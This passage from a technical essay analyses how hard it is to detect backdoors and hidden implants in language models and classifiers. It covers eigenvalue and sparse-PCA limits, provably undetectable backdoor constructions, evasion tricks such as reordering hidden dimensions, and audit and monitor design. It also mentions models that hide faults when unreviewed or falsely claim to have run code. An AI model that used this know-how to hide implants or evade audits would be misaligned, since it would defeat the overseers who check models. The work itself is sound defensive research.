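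These results concern individual conversations, and a wide natural range does much less to hide a shift that affects all of them. A clean model may reach some point along an axis in 1% of conversations. If an implant moved the average conversation to that point, δ would be 2.33 in the Gaussian case, and an auditor could easily detect the shift by averaging over prompts.

The size of a difference in activations is also a poor guide to its effect. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how far apart the activations for positive and negative examples were and how well steering worked. This is compatible with the bound, which sets a maximum effect for a shift of a given strength but no minimum. An auditor therefore cannot infer serious harm from a large shift.

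*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) challenges the first view more directly. Madl trained a teacher model to agree with users' false claims, then trained a student to imitate the teacher's outputs. The training ignored words that signal agreement or correction, so the student was never directly trained to say "yes" or "right". It still acquired about 63% of the teacher's tendency to agree with false claims, and four audits in two model families failed to detect the change.

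This shows that a large change in behaviour can escape several reasonable audits, though the activations may still have contained enough signal for a different test to find it. The behaviour also depended on the prompt. The student hardly used the words of agreement on neutral factual questions that contained no claim from the user, so an audit with only such questions could have missed the change, just as it would miss a behaviour whose trigger was absent from the prompts.

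Harmful implants are hardest to detect when the supplier has openly fine-tuned the model, because the auditor must then distinguish the implant from the differences between harmless fine-tunes. In the earlier example, an implant of unknown direction could have a δ of up to 3.5 and still escape reliable detection, even with unlimited prompts. That is enough to raise a behaviour's frequency from 1% to 88%. If the auditor had the right candidate direction, the limit on δ would be 0.66, and the frequency could rise only to about 5%.

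## Can a direction be present in the data and still be infeasible to find?

Most of the implants that escaped detection so far did so because the auditor's data held too little evidence. This is a statistical limit, and it applies to every test, however long it runs. An implant can also escape when the data hold enough evidence but extracting it would take too long. This computational limit applies only to tests that finish in a feasible time, which theorists usually take to mean polynomial time. A test runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the data.

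If the planted direction can point anywhere, the limit on what any test can detect is practically the same as the limit on what a fast test can detect, because the largest eigenvalue is quick to compute and no test is reliable below the BBP threshold. The limits differ if the auditor knows that the direction is sparse, with only k non-zero coordinates. Searching every set of k coordinates can then detect directions that PCA misses, but it would take far longer than the age of the universe.

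### The cost of searching

Extra variance along a sparse direction changes only a k × k block of the covariance matrix. Berthet and Rigollet (2013), in *Optimal Detection of Sparse Principal Components in High Dimension*, analyse a test that computes the largest eigenvalue of every such block in the sample covariance matrix and flags the data if the highest one is too large. A block has only k dimensions, so in a clean model its eigenvalues stay much closer to 1 than those of the full matrix. As with a list of candidate directions, the number of prompts needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of blocks. There are fewer than d^k blocks, so the test detects spikes of order

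θ = √(k log d/n),

and Berthet and Rigollet prove that no test can detect much weaker ones. The dense threshold, √(d/n), has d in place of k log d.

Ignoring constant factors, the statistical limit for d = n = 4,096 and k = 16 is about 0.18, compared with 1 for a direction that is not sparse. But there are about 3 × 10⁴⁴ blocks, and a computer that checked 10¹⁸ per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to check them all.

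A fast alternative is to compare the variance of each coordinate with its clean value. If the non-zero entries of v are equal in size, the implant adds θ/k to the variance of k coordinates. The highest of d clean sample variances is about 2√(log d/n) above 1, so the implant shows once θ is of order

θ = k√(log d/n),

or about 0.72 in the example. Berthet and Rigollet (2013), in *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA*, prove the same rate for any sparse direction. They use semidefinite programming, which replaces the search over blocks with a smooth optimisation problem that a computer can solve quickly. Fast tests thus need a spike √k times as strong as the exhaustive search does, or k times as many prompts.

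Constant factors matter at this size, so the last column of the table gives the approximate spike at which each test reaches 95% power with a 5% false-positive rate. These values assume that the direction's 16 non-zero entries are each 1/4 or −1/4.

| Weakest detectable spike (d = n = 4,096, k = 16) | Ignoring constants | For 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| Search over all sparse directions | 0.18 | about 0.43 |
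| Fast test that uses sparsity | 0.72 | about 1.2 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 1 | about 1.3 |

Knowing that the direction is sparse barely helps the fast test here, while the search would detect implants about a third as strong. Ignoring constants, the fast test's threshold, k√(log d/n), exceeds the dense threshold once k is above 22, so the auditor may as well use PCA. The published guarantees are looser, with constants of 15 and 23 in front of the two rates, and for k = 16 the first guarantee applies only above about 51,000 prompts.

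### Why a faster test is unlikely

Finding the block with the largest eigenvalue is NP-complete in general, so probably no fast method works on every matrix. But an auditor only needs a method that works on typical random data, and some problems that are hard in the worst case are easy on average.

Berthet and Rigollet therefore relate the task to the planted clique problem, which computer scientists believe to be hard on typical instances too. In this problem, each pair of m points is connected with probability 1/2. Someone may then have chosen κ of the points and connected them all to one another, forming a clique, and the goal is to tell whether this happened. Chance alone produces cliques of up to about 2 log₂ m points, so an exhaustive search can detect a planted clique larger than that. The known polynomial-time algorithms need κ to be at least of order √m. For 4,096 points, these sizes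 are 24 and 64, and the hard cases lie roughly between them.

The proof turns a graph into a data set. Some of the graph's vertices stand for coordinates and others for samples. An entry is 1 if its sample and coordinate are connected and −1 if they are not. The proof then multiplies each sample by a random sign. Without a planted clique, the result is noise with variance 1 in every direction. A planted clique gives each of its samples the same sign in all of the clique's coordinates, which adds variance along a sparse direction. A fast test for spikes well below k√(log d/n) would therefore be a fast test for cliques much smaller than √m.

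If the planted clique problem is hard, k√(log d/n) is the computational limit, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof covers cases where k is at most about √d and there are fewer samples than dimensions. It produces data made up of 1s and −1s, so it applies to tests that must work for a broad class of distributions. Brennan and Bresler later proved a version for Gaussian data.

As of September 2026, the planted clique conjecture had been neither proved nor refuted. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reports that no polynomial-time algorithm is known for cliques of smaller order than √m, after decades of attempts. It also lists several families of algorithms that provably fail on cliques that small, including low-degree polynomials and sum-of-squares relaxations, which are among the strongest general methods. Both findings support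 the conjecture but don't prove it. A proof would also establish that P ≠ NP, while a single polynomial-time algorithm for such cliques would refute the conjecture. The limits for constant shifts and for dense directions don't depend on the conjecture.

### Weight vectors as samples

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that this gap can also arise in machine learning. In their setup, a dishonest trainer delivers a classifier with a backdoor, a secret that lets its owner change the classifier's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. They prove that, for certain networks, no efficient algorithm can tell such a classifier from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and the training data. Cryptographers call this white-box undetectability.

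One of the proofs concerns a network with a single hidden layer of m neurons. Each neuron has a vector of d random weights, which training leaves unchanged. An honest trainer draws these vectors from N(0, I), while a dishonest one draws them from N(0, I + θvv′), where v is sparse and secret. Telling the two apart is the detection problem above, with each neuron's weight vector as one sample. The sample size is therefore m, the width of the layer, regardless of the number of prompts.

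The theorem assumes that the planted clique problem is hard. It applies when m is proportional to d, k is up to √d, and θ is a constant below √(d/m). If θ were larger, the largest eigenvalue would reveal the planted direction.

For such a network, the theorem also rules out audits based on activations. Anyone who has the weights can compute the activations for any prompt, so an efficient activation test that worked would also be an efficient test of the weights. Running more prompts doesn't help unless the auditor happens to get one the owner has used to trigger the backdoor.

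The theorem doesn't apply to the weights of a language model, which are not independent Gaussian vectors even if the model is clean. The mathematics of sparse spikes does carry over to language models, with prompts in place of neurons. The table above applies if whitened activations are Gaussian and an implant adds variance along a sparse direction. However, the computational limit protects an attacker much less than it does in the theorem's setting, because an auditor can usually run more prompts, whereas the width of a layer is fixed. At θ = 0.5, the exhaustive search would need about 3,100 prompts and the fast test about 22,000, so an auditor using the fast test would need about seven times as many.

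It also matters which coordinates the direction is sparse in. Whitening mixes correlated coordinates, so a direction with 16 non-zero entries in the original activations will usually have thousands after whitening. The auditor could still list the possible directions, but the hardness proofs assume that the clean coordinates are independent and may not hold when they aren't. If the planted signal is instead a constant shift along a sparse direction, fast tests on the coordinates of the average activation, such as the highest score and the higher criticism, come close to the statistical limit.

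Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a direction along which the weights bunch at regular, closely spaced intervals, leaving their mean and covariance almost unchanged. With unlimited time, a test would need only a moderate number of weight vectors to detect the bunching. An efficient test would also solve problems that cryptographers rely on being hard, about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that covariance-based defences such as spectral signatures and SPECTRE can't detect either kind of backdoor unless they solve the underlying hard problem.

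An auditor who sees only a model's answers faces a broader limit. Goldwasser and colleagues show how a trainer could use digital signatures to add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the original and altered models disagree. Comparing the two models' answers therefore doesn't help the auditor, however many prompts they run. This guarantee covers only the answers, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the added computation from someone who inspects the weights.

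### Extensions to trained classifiers

In May 2026, two groups tried to extend white-box undetectability to trained image classifiers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about the fully connected layers at the end of a classifier. The theorem compares a backdoored model with a reference model. Both have Gaussian noise added to some columns of their weight matrices, but only the backdoored model has a sparse spike hidden in the noise. Subtracting the original weights leaves Gaussian vectors with or without a spike, so telling the two models apart is as hard as detecting a sparse direction.

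The theorem assumes that this detection problem is hard, that the original classifier decides nearly all inputs by a clear margin, and that the noise is too small to overcome that margin. The hardness assumption is too broad when k = √d. With t altered columns, it covers any spike of smaller order than k√(log d/t), including a spike of 2√(d/t), which a test of the largest eigenvalue would detect. The experiments use k = √d, so the theorem needs a stricter condition to cover them.

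Choudhary and colleagues tested three architectures on three datasets. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the backdoor worked on 93.5% to 99.6% of the images meant to activate it, and on the other two datasets on 60.8% to 95.5%. Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, defined as the absolute difference between the shares of backdoored and reference models that a detector flags. Chance alone would produce a value above zero, because each share came from only ten models, so the totals are more informative. Neural Cleanse flagged 30 of the 90 backdoored models and 31 of the 90 reference models, which is no better than chance. UNICORN flagged 28 backdoored models and 15 reference models, which suggests a weak signal.

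A simpler test, measuring accuracy on ordinary images, would have exposed some of these backdoors. On CIFAR-10, the reference ResNet-18 models averaged 86.8% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points between models. The backdoored versions averaged 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. If these accuracies are roughly Gaussian, flagging every model below 85% would catch about 94% of the backdoored ones and almost none of the others. The backdoored vision transformers, however, lost less than 1.5 points of accuracy on every dataset.

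This doesn't contradict the theorem, which implies only that the advantage of any efficient test shrinks to zero as the layers get wider. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how quickly, because the planted clique conjecture doesn't specify a rate. They also note that some algorithms are faster than exhaustive search but still take more than polynomial time. The theorem therefore gives no number for a network of a particular size.

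The reference model is the most disputed part of the argument. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that ordinary training doesn't produce noisy weights, so the proof doesn't compare the backdoored model with a naturally occurring one. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the reference gives the same answers as the original model, so any sound detector has to pass it. A detector that can't tell the backdoored model from the reference then has to pass the backdoored model too. In their tests, the original and the reference agreed on between 97.2% and 99.97% of images.

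Which side is right depends on the auditor's null hypothesis. An auditor who cares only about what the model does has to accept the reference as clean. An auditor who wants to know whether somebody tampered with the weights can treat the noise as evidence, since few honest suppliers would add it. The noise is easy to detect if the original weights are public.

Eggen and colleagues build their backdoor by strengthening a direction that the trained model already uses to tell two classes apart, rather than by hiding one in noise. As with activations, an eigenvalue outside the Marchenko–Pastur range could come from a learned feature or from the backdoor, and they conjecture that no practical test can tell which. Their discussion refers to a formal guarantee, but they acknowledge in the limitations that they haven't proved white-box undetectability. They also can't say how small the spike has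 to be. The proof for random networks doesn't apply here because the direction is not random and an auditor could estimate it.

The experiments covered 16 pairs of classes on two architectures and four image datasets. The backdoor moved between 85% and 100% of altered images from the first class to the second. The same images fooled the clean models in 0% to 96% of cases, so for some pairs the backdoor added little. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by up to nine percentage points, and Neural Cleanse detected none of the backdoors. All of this assumes the auditor has no clean model and can't train one. An auditor who had the clean model would see that only the output layer had changed.

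### A backdoor that unlimited computing power cannot detect

Computational undetectability lasts only until someone finds a fast algorithm for the underlying problem. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) avoids this weakness for a certain class of deep networks by proving that the weights of honest and backdoored models have almost the same distribution. Even a test with unlimited time can therefore hardly distinguish them.

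They measure the difference by total variation distance, the largest amount by which any test's power can exceed its false-positive rate. If the first layer compresses N input numbers to m, this distance is at most of order √(m/N), ignoring logarithmic factors. They also describe a fast test whose power exceeds its false-positive rate by about this much, so the bound is nearly exact.

The proof uses the second moment of the likelihood ratio, as does the argument for undetectability below the BBP threshold. The backdoor is a change to the input that the first layer almost cancels. A random layer without a backdoor already almost cancels an enormous number of such changes, and that number varies little between random draws of the layer. Forcing the layer to almost cancel one particular change therefore hardly affects the distribution of its weights. As N/m grows, the second moment approaches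 1, which is stronger than contiguity because the power of every test falls to its false-positive rate.

The strength of this guarantee depends on how much the layer compresses its input. Ignoring constants, the layer would have to compress its input 10,000-fold to keep every test's advantage below 1%. The demonstration network compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers, for which √(m/N) is 0.57, so the theorem guarantees very little there. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact distance for such sizes to future work.

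The theorem also places strict conditions on the network:

- The first layer is a compressing matrix of random Gaussian weights that training never changes.
- The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences between their inputs too much, which also means that none of them can compress.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

An ordinary classifier with ten outputs violates the second condition, because it has to compress somewhere after the first layer. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore used a network that turns pictures of clothing into vectors. Language models don't meet the conditions either, since they learn their first layer in training.

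The backdoor's effect is limited as well. It lets its owner find pairs of very different inputs that the model treats as almost identical, but on ordinary inputs the model behaves like an honest one. The proof needs an assumption about lattices only to show that nobody else can find equally close pairs. A backdoor without that property may be worthless. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the lattice-based backdoor from 2022 lacks it, because anyone can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the secret provides.

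For language models, the closest result is a 2024 construction by Kalavasis and colleagues, which relies on a cryptographic technique for scrambling programs. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the construction is far too inefficient to use, and that even the honest models in the comparison must contain scrambled programs.

### Neutralizing without detecting

Goldwasser and colleagues also ask whether a defender can disable a backdoor without knowing that it exists. In the networks with random layers, including those of Bogdanov and colleagues, a dishonest trainer differs from an honest one only in how it chooses random numbers. A customer who supplies those numbers and can verify that the trainer used them can therefore prevent the backdoor. This works if the customer is only renting computing power, but it is much harder if the customer also depends on the trainer's expertise and can't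 specify the training procedure.

A defender can also protect a finished model by running it on several copies of each input with random noise added and averaging the results. The averaged answer can't change sharply between two nearby inputs, so a backdoor that relies on small changes stops working, whatever the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this without any assumption about the model, but the defender has to know how large the attacker's changes can be. More noise protects against larger changes but makes the model less accurate. An attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a backdoor that uses bigger changes.

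Choudhary and colleagues also conclude that research should move from detecting backdoors to neutralizing them. They tried to do this by fine-tuning for 20 passes through a small set of clean images. This reduced the backdoor's success rate from 80.4% to 3.1% for ResNet-18 on pictures of house numbers, but left it above 99% for two of the three architectures on CIFAR-10. Eggen and colleagues limited the size of the weights as much as they could without losing more than 5% accuracy. In one case, this cut the backdoor's success rate from 88% to 35%, not far above the 27% that the same images achieved on the clean model, but the rate stayed above 70% in 14 of the 16 cases.

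A defender who can't detect the backdoor also can't easily check whether such a treatment has worked. In one of the CIFAR-10 networks, a single epoch of fine-tuning raised accuracy from 74.1% to 79.1%, almost the level of the clean model, while the backdoor remained fully effective.

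## What can an audit with few prompts conclude?

An audit that flags nothing rules out only the implants that the test would very probably have caught, so it doesn't show that the model is clean. The auditor can calculate how strong an implant must be for the test to catch it that reliably. A useful audit report therefore states the kind of implant, the smallest strength the audit could reliably detect, the power at that strength and the false-positive rate.

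### An audit of 500 prompts

Suppose an auditor runs 500 prompts, five wordings of each of 100 templates, and records the last-token activation at each of a model's 32 layers. Each activation has d = 4,096 dimensions. For comparison, the developer supplies 40,960 activations per layer from the clean model on other prompts of the same kind. The auditor uses the norm test and wants a 5% false-positive rate and 95% power to detect a constant shift in an unknown direction.

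The null hypothesis is that the suspect model's activations have the same mean as the clean model's at every layer. This is appropriate if the supplier says the model is unchanged. If the supplier has openly fine-tuned it, the null hypothesis must also allow for harmless shifts, and the smallest detectable implant will be larger than in the calculation below.

With 500 independent prompts, a known background and a single layer, the audit could detect δ = 0.79. Three corrections raise this figure.

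The first is for the effective sample size. If whitened activations from the same template have a correlation of 0.25, the variance of the overall average is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2 times what it would be for independent prompts. The 500 prompts then give the same precision as 250 independent ones, and the smallest detectable shift rises to 1.11.

Next, the auditor has to estimate the mean and covariance of the background. With so many clean activations, the error in the mean hardly matters. Estimating the covariance from ten observations per dimension multiplies the effective signal nδ² by √(1 − 0.1), or 0.95, which raises the smallest detectable shift to 1.15.

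The auditor runs 32 tests, one per layer. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%, each test can have a rate of only 0.05/32, or 0.16%. This raises the cutoff from 1.645 to 2.96 standard deviations and the smallest detectable shift to 1.35. The correction is stricter than necessary because each layer's activation contains most of the previous layer's. The auditor could find a more accurate cutoff by repeating the whole audit on random sets of clean prompts and recording the highest score across layers each time.

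After these corrections, the audit is only as sensitive as an ideal audit of one layer with about 170 prompts. If it flags nothing, the auditor can say the audit had at least a 95% chance of detecting any constant shift of δ = 1.35 or more in the last-token activations at any of the 32 layers, on prompts like these. A shift of that strength could still raise a behaviour's frequency from 1% to about 17%, by the bound in the section on undetected implants.

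An audit can conclude much less about an implant that varies from prompt to prompt. Even with 500 independent prompts, a known background and one layer, the largest-eigenvalue test reaches 95% power only when θ is at least about 4.3, which more than doubles the standard deviation along v. If the auditor keeps just one prompt from each template, θ must be at least about 13.

The audit provides the least evidence about triggers. It has a 95% chance of including a given trigger only if at least 0.6% of prompts contain that trigger. If the trigger depends on the template rather than the wording, at least 3% of templates must contain it.

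### When implants are rare

The probability that a flagged model is altered can differ greatly from the test's power, because it also depends on how common implants are.

Suppose a model hub screens 100,000 models and 1 in 1,000 carries an implant. With 95% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the test flags 95 of the 100 models with implants and 4,995 of the 99,900 without, so only 1.9% of the flagged models carry an implant. Passing the test is more informative, because only about 1 in 19,000 of the models that pass carries an implant strong enough for the test to detect reliably.

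If the false-positive rate were 0.1%, about half of the flagged models would be altered. Under the Gaussian assumptions, the norm test needs only 44% more prompts to reach this rate. But to show with 95% confidence that the rate on real models is below 0.1%, an auditor needs to test 2,995 clean models with no false alarms, compared with 59 to show that it is below 5%.

Few studies test enough clean models to estimate a detector's false positive rate precisely. One exception is *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026), which used 320 clean models, each fine-tuned with its own random seed and data. The detector flagged seven of them, or 2.2%, so its true false positive rate is below 4.07% with 95% confidence. It also flagged 85% of the backdoored models. At those rates, if 1 in 1,000 models on a hub were backdoored, fewer than 4% of the models flagged there would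 be backdoored.

The hub could retest the flagged models with fresh prompts. If false alarms were due to chance in the choice of prompts, a second test would raise the share of altered models among those flagged from 1.9% to 27%. But a false alarm caused by something about the model itself, such as harmless fine-tuning, will probably happen again. When Bulut had the seven flagged clean models reviewed again with slightly different instructions, the detector still flagged five of them.

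### More prompts, better candidates or deeper access

The table changes one thing at a time in the 500-prompt audit.

| Change to the audit | Smallest detectable shift (δ) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.35 |
| One layer instead of 32 | 1.15 |
| 500 unrelated prompts instead of 100 templates | 0.96 |
| 10,000 candidate directions at each layer | 0.45 |
| 5,000 prompts from 1,000 templates | 0.44 |
| Direction and layer known | 0.22 |

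A list of 10,000 candidate directions that includes the right one helps about as much as using ten times as many prompts. Using 500 unrelated prompts instead of the templates takes no more computing time and makes the test as sensitive as doubling the number of templates would. Running the same prompts through the clean base model can help more than any of these, until differences between harmless fine-tunes limit what the test can detect.

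Goyal, Cen and Ho measured such trade-offs experimentally in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026). One of their three tasks was to decide whether a language model's reply was a lie. They trained probes, which were small neural networks, on labelled transcripts from four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They varied the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000, the size of the probe, and its input. The input was either the text alone, the text and a summary of the word probabilities, or both of these and up to six hidden layers.

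The probes reached an average AUC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Adding the hidden layer closest to the output raised this to 0.98, and with that layer, 100 transcripts were enough to reach 0.92. Each further layer raised the AUC by 0.01 or less on average. Making the probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts. For Mistral's model, however, deeper layers kept helping, and more transcripts could make up for missing layers.

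This experiment concerns supervised lie detection, so it does not show how many prompts it takes to find an unknown implant. The probes estimate a direction from activations labeled as lies or not, and an auditor looking for an unknown implant has no such labels. The probes also did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With all the data and all six layers, their average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and more training data usually made this slightly worse. The learned direction probably did not match the new kind of lie, just as a candidate direction fails when it differs from the planted one.

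The value of access to hidden layers also depended on the task. In experiments with small classifiers, Goyal and colleagues found that this access barely improved estimates of how differently a classifier treats two groups. More queries and a larger probe helped more. But access was essential for detecting whether a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. A probe given only the classifier's yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, however much data it had.

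### Inspecting the weights

An auditor with access to both the clean and the altered weights can inspect the difference between them without running any prompts. The difference is fixed, so it has no sampling noise, and it contains whatever produces the hidden behaviour, even if the auditor never finds the trigger. As with activations, the auditor still needs a collection of harmless fine-tunes for comparison.

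Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, which caught 56–100% of triggered completions, combines the two kinds of evidence. It takes the top 20 singular vectors of the change in each layer's attention output matrix, and the top 20 for each layer's feed-forward output matrix. It records the lowest and highest cosine between the activations and each vector while the model processes ordinary text. It then flags any new text whose activations have a cosine outside the recorded range for at least one vector.

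If n texts come from the same distribution, the latest one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, this design's false-positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% requires 256,000 ordinary texts. The actual rate can be much lower, because one unusual text often sets records along many directions at once.

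The weights were most useful where activations alone were unreliable. On five models with backdoors from poisoned human feedback, the monitor caught 98.7–100% of harmful prompts containing the trigger, with a false-positive rate of at most 2%. A test based on the size of the activation difference caught 11.5–97.4%. In one of these models, principal component analysis of the activations separated the triggered prompts when the sample contained 313 of them but not when it contained 10.

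The monitor worked better on low-rank adapters than on fully fine-tuned models, where the average detection rate for one kind of trigger was only 56%. It can detect a backdoor only if someone uses the trigger while the monitor is running. Zhong and Raghunathan note that an attacker could evade the monitor by reordering the model's hidden dimensions, although the weights would then differ from the base model's by a suspiciously large amount.

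Other methods look for the hidden behaviour in the weights. Bulut tested this on Google's small Gemma 3 270M model. When the prompt contained a secret phrase, the backdoored model wrote code that sent web requests to the wrong host. A script produced a one-page list of the words that the weight change affected most, compared with 22 to 30 clean fine-tunes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read this list along with a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40.

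The method was less reliable for other backdoors. It flagged 6 of 15 models that sent an extra request and none of 12 that changed a single character of the host name. The 47 models came from only 16 random seeds, so they are not independent observations. Bulut resampled whole seeds and obtained a 95% interval of 73–96% for the detection rate.

A check that ran the models did at least as well. It gave the clean and suspect models the same six ordinary tasks with their correct answers, 12 runs in all, and listed the words that the suspect model made more likely than the clean model did. With this list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models. None of the tasks contained the secret phrase, but the backdoored models had become more likely to write the wrong host even without it. Six prompts were enough because the tasks happened to involve the behaviour the attacker had changed.

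An attacker can train this kind of leak away, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did with their penalised backdoors, but that hardly affected their best weight-based method. That method translates the main directions of the weight change into words, using a matrix that estimates how later layers of the base model transform each direction. It ranked a word that named the backdoor among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings. Reordering the hidden units hid the backdoor from the weight-based methods but not from comparisons of outputs and activations, so an auditor needs both kinds of method. The ranking requires knowing which word to look for, so it can be used to compare methods but not to detect an unknown backdoor.

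An auditor can also look for the trigger itself. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) ranks every token by how strongly the weight difference acts on it, using the token's typical input at each layer of the clean model. This doesn't require running the suspect model. The method has to correct the raw ranking, which is unreliable because every fine-tune of the same base model amplifies some of the same directions. The auditor still has to try any trigger found this way on the suspect model, because finding one does not prove that a backdoor exists, as Petrowitsch and colleagues' harmless controls showed.

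### Screening adapters

Adapters are small files that many people share online, so a hub might want to screen them in bulk. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to do this, using 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three model families. Each adapter changed four attention matrices in one layer. For each matrix, the researchers calculated five numbers, including the largest singular value of the change, its share of the total, and how evenly the singular values are spread. A logistic regression then combined the 20 numbers into a score.

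The classifier made no mistakes on 50 new harmless adapters and 50 new poisoned ones per family. But with only 50 harmless adapters tested, the false-positive rate for a family could still be as high as 5.8%. At that rate, if 1 in 1,000 adapters on a hub were poisoned, fewer than 2% of the flagged adapters would be poisoned.

The new adapters also closely resembled the training data, with the same two kinds of trigger, the same range of poisoning rates and the same harmless datasets. Each new model family requires its own labelled collection. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did not test an attacker who spreads the change over more directions to evade the classifier.

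Other results suggest that the signature depends on how the attacker trained the adapter. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) perfectly separated backdoored from clean adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using simple measures of the size of the weight change. In the 500-adapter study, however, overall size was the least informative of the five numbers, with an average AUC of 0.57 to 0.61 when used alone. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters when it used Bulut's weight summary, which does not learn from labelled backdoors. Part of the summary was empty because these adapters did not change the feed-forward matrix it examines. The check that ran the models on six tasks found 41 of the 48.

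### Scanning for altered safety training

A few prompts can be enough to measure a relevant direction when an auditor suspects a particular kind of alteration, such as the removal of a model's safety training. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, used 16 pairs of similar prompts for each of three concepts. In one pair, the harmful prompt is about building an explosive device at home and the harmless one is about building a birdhouse at home. The scanner subtracts the average activation for the harmless prompts from the average for the harmful ones, then measures the separation between the two groups along that direction in standard deviations. A separation above 3.5 counts as a pass, and one below 2 suggests that safety training is missing.

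Messenger tested 14 model configurations, including ordinary chat models, base models and versions that other people had modified to comply with harmful requests. When the thresholds for each model came only from the other 13, the scanner classified 10 of the 14 correctly (71%). With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 92%.

Two of the scanner's four errors may be labeling mistakes. For example, it flagged a Mistral chat model that was labeled safe but complied with 95% of harmful requests in a separate test. The other two errors were real misses, in models that complied with nearly every harmful request but had separations of 4.5 and 5.5. In one, the modification had rotated the direction without bringing the groups closer together, which a comparison with the clean model's direction could reveal. In the other, both the separation and the direction were intact.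 Scanning more layers did not detect either model.

Sixteen pairs are also too few for a precise measurement. Messenger resampled the pairs and found that the 95% interval for the separation was typically 3.4 standard deviations wide. The interval included the pass mark in 62% of cases.

Calculating the direction and the separation from the same prompts also exaggerates the separation. For two groups of 16 unrelated prompts with no real difference between them, a rough calculation gives an apparent separation of √(PR/8) standard deviations, where PR is the participation ratio of the activations. That is 1.1 when PR is 10 and 3.5 when PR is 100, which is the pass mark. The bias was probably smaller in this study, because the prompts in each pair were similar and the two base models had separations of only 0.5 and 0.7. An auditor can avoid the bias by calculating the direction from some pairs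 and measuring the separation on others.

### Looking for hidden behaviour by further training

If neither the prompts nor the weights reveal a behaviour, the auditor can test how easily the model learns it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train the suspect model on obvious examples of a behaviour, updating only a random 3–25% of the trainable parameters. They hypothesise that a model that already has the behaviour in some situations needs only a small change to show it everywhere. The test can't distinguish such a model from others if so few parameters can change that no model learns the behaviour, or so many that every model does.

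One test of the method used five versions of Qwen3-8B, each with a different hidden fault, such as leaving out obvious risks. The fault appeared only when the instructions said that nobody would review the answers. Ten kinds of adversarial prompt brought out the fault no more often in these models than in clean controls. After 100 training steps with 5% of the parameters, every faulty model showed its fault more strongly than its control did, even though the training examples did not contain the trigger.

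The method also worked on seven models from *AuditBench*, although the training examples were only related to the hidden behaviours. The researchers chose these seven partly because the models showed their behaviours clearly, so the result may be better than an auditor should expect.

A test without an implant used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code. Training 5% of the adapter's parameters brought out this behaviour 64% as strongly as training all of them. For lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in the model, the figure was zero.

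Like a list of candidate directions, this method only tests what the auditor thinks of. Each suspected behaviour needs its own examples, several training runs, and a control model or control behaviours for comparison. A positive result does not reveal the trigger. Kane and colleagues did not establish false-positive or false-negative rates, so an auditor can't yet turn a negative result into a bound like the one for the 500-prompt audit.
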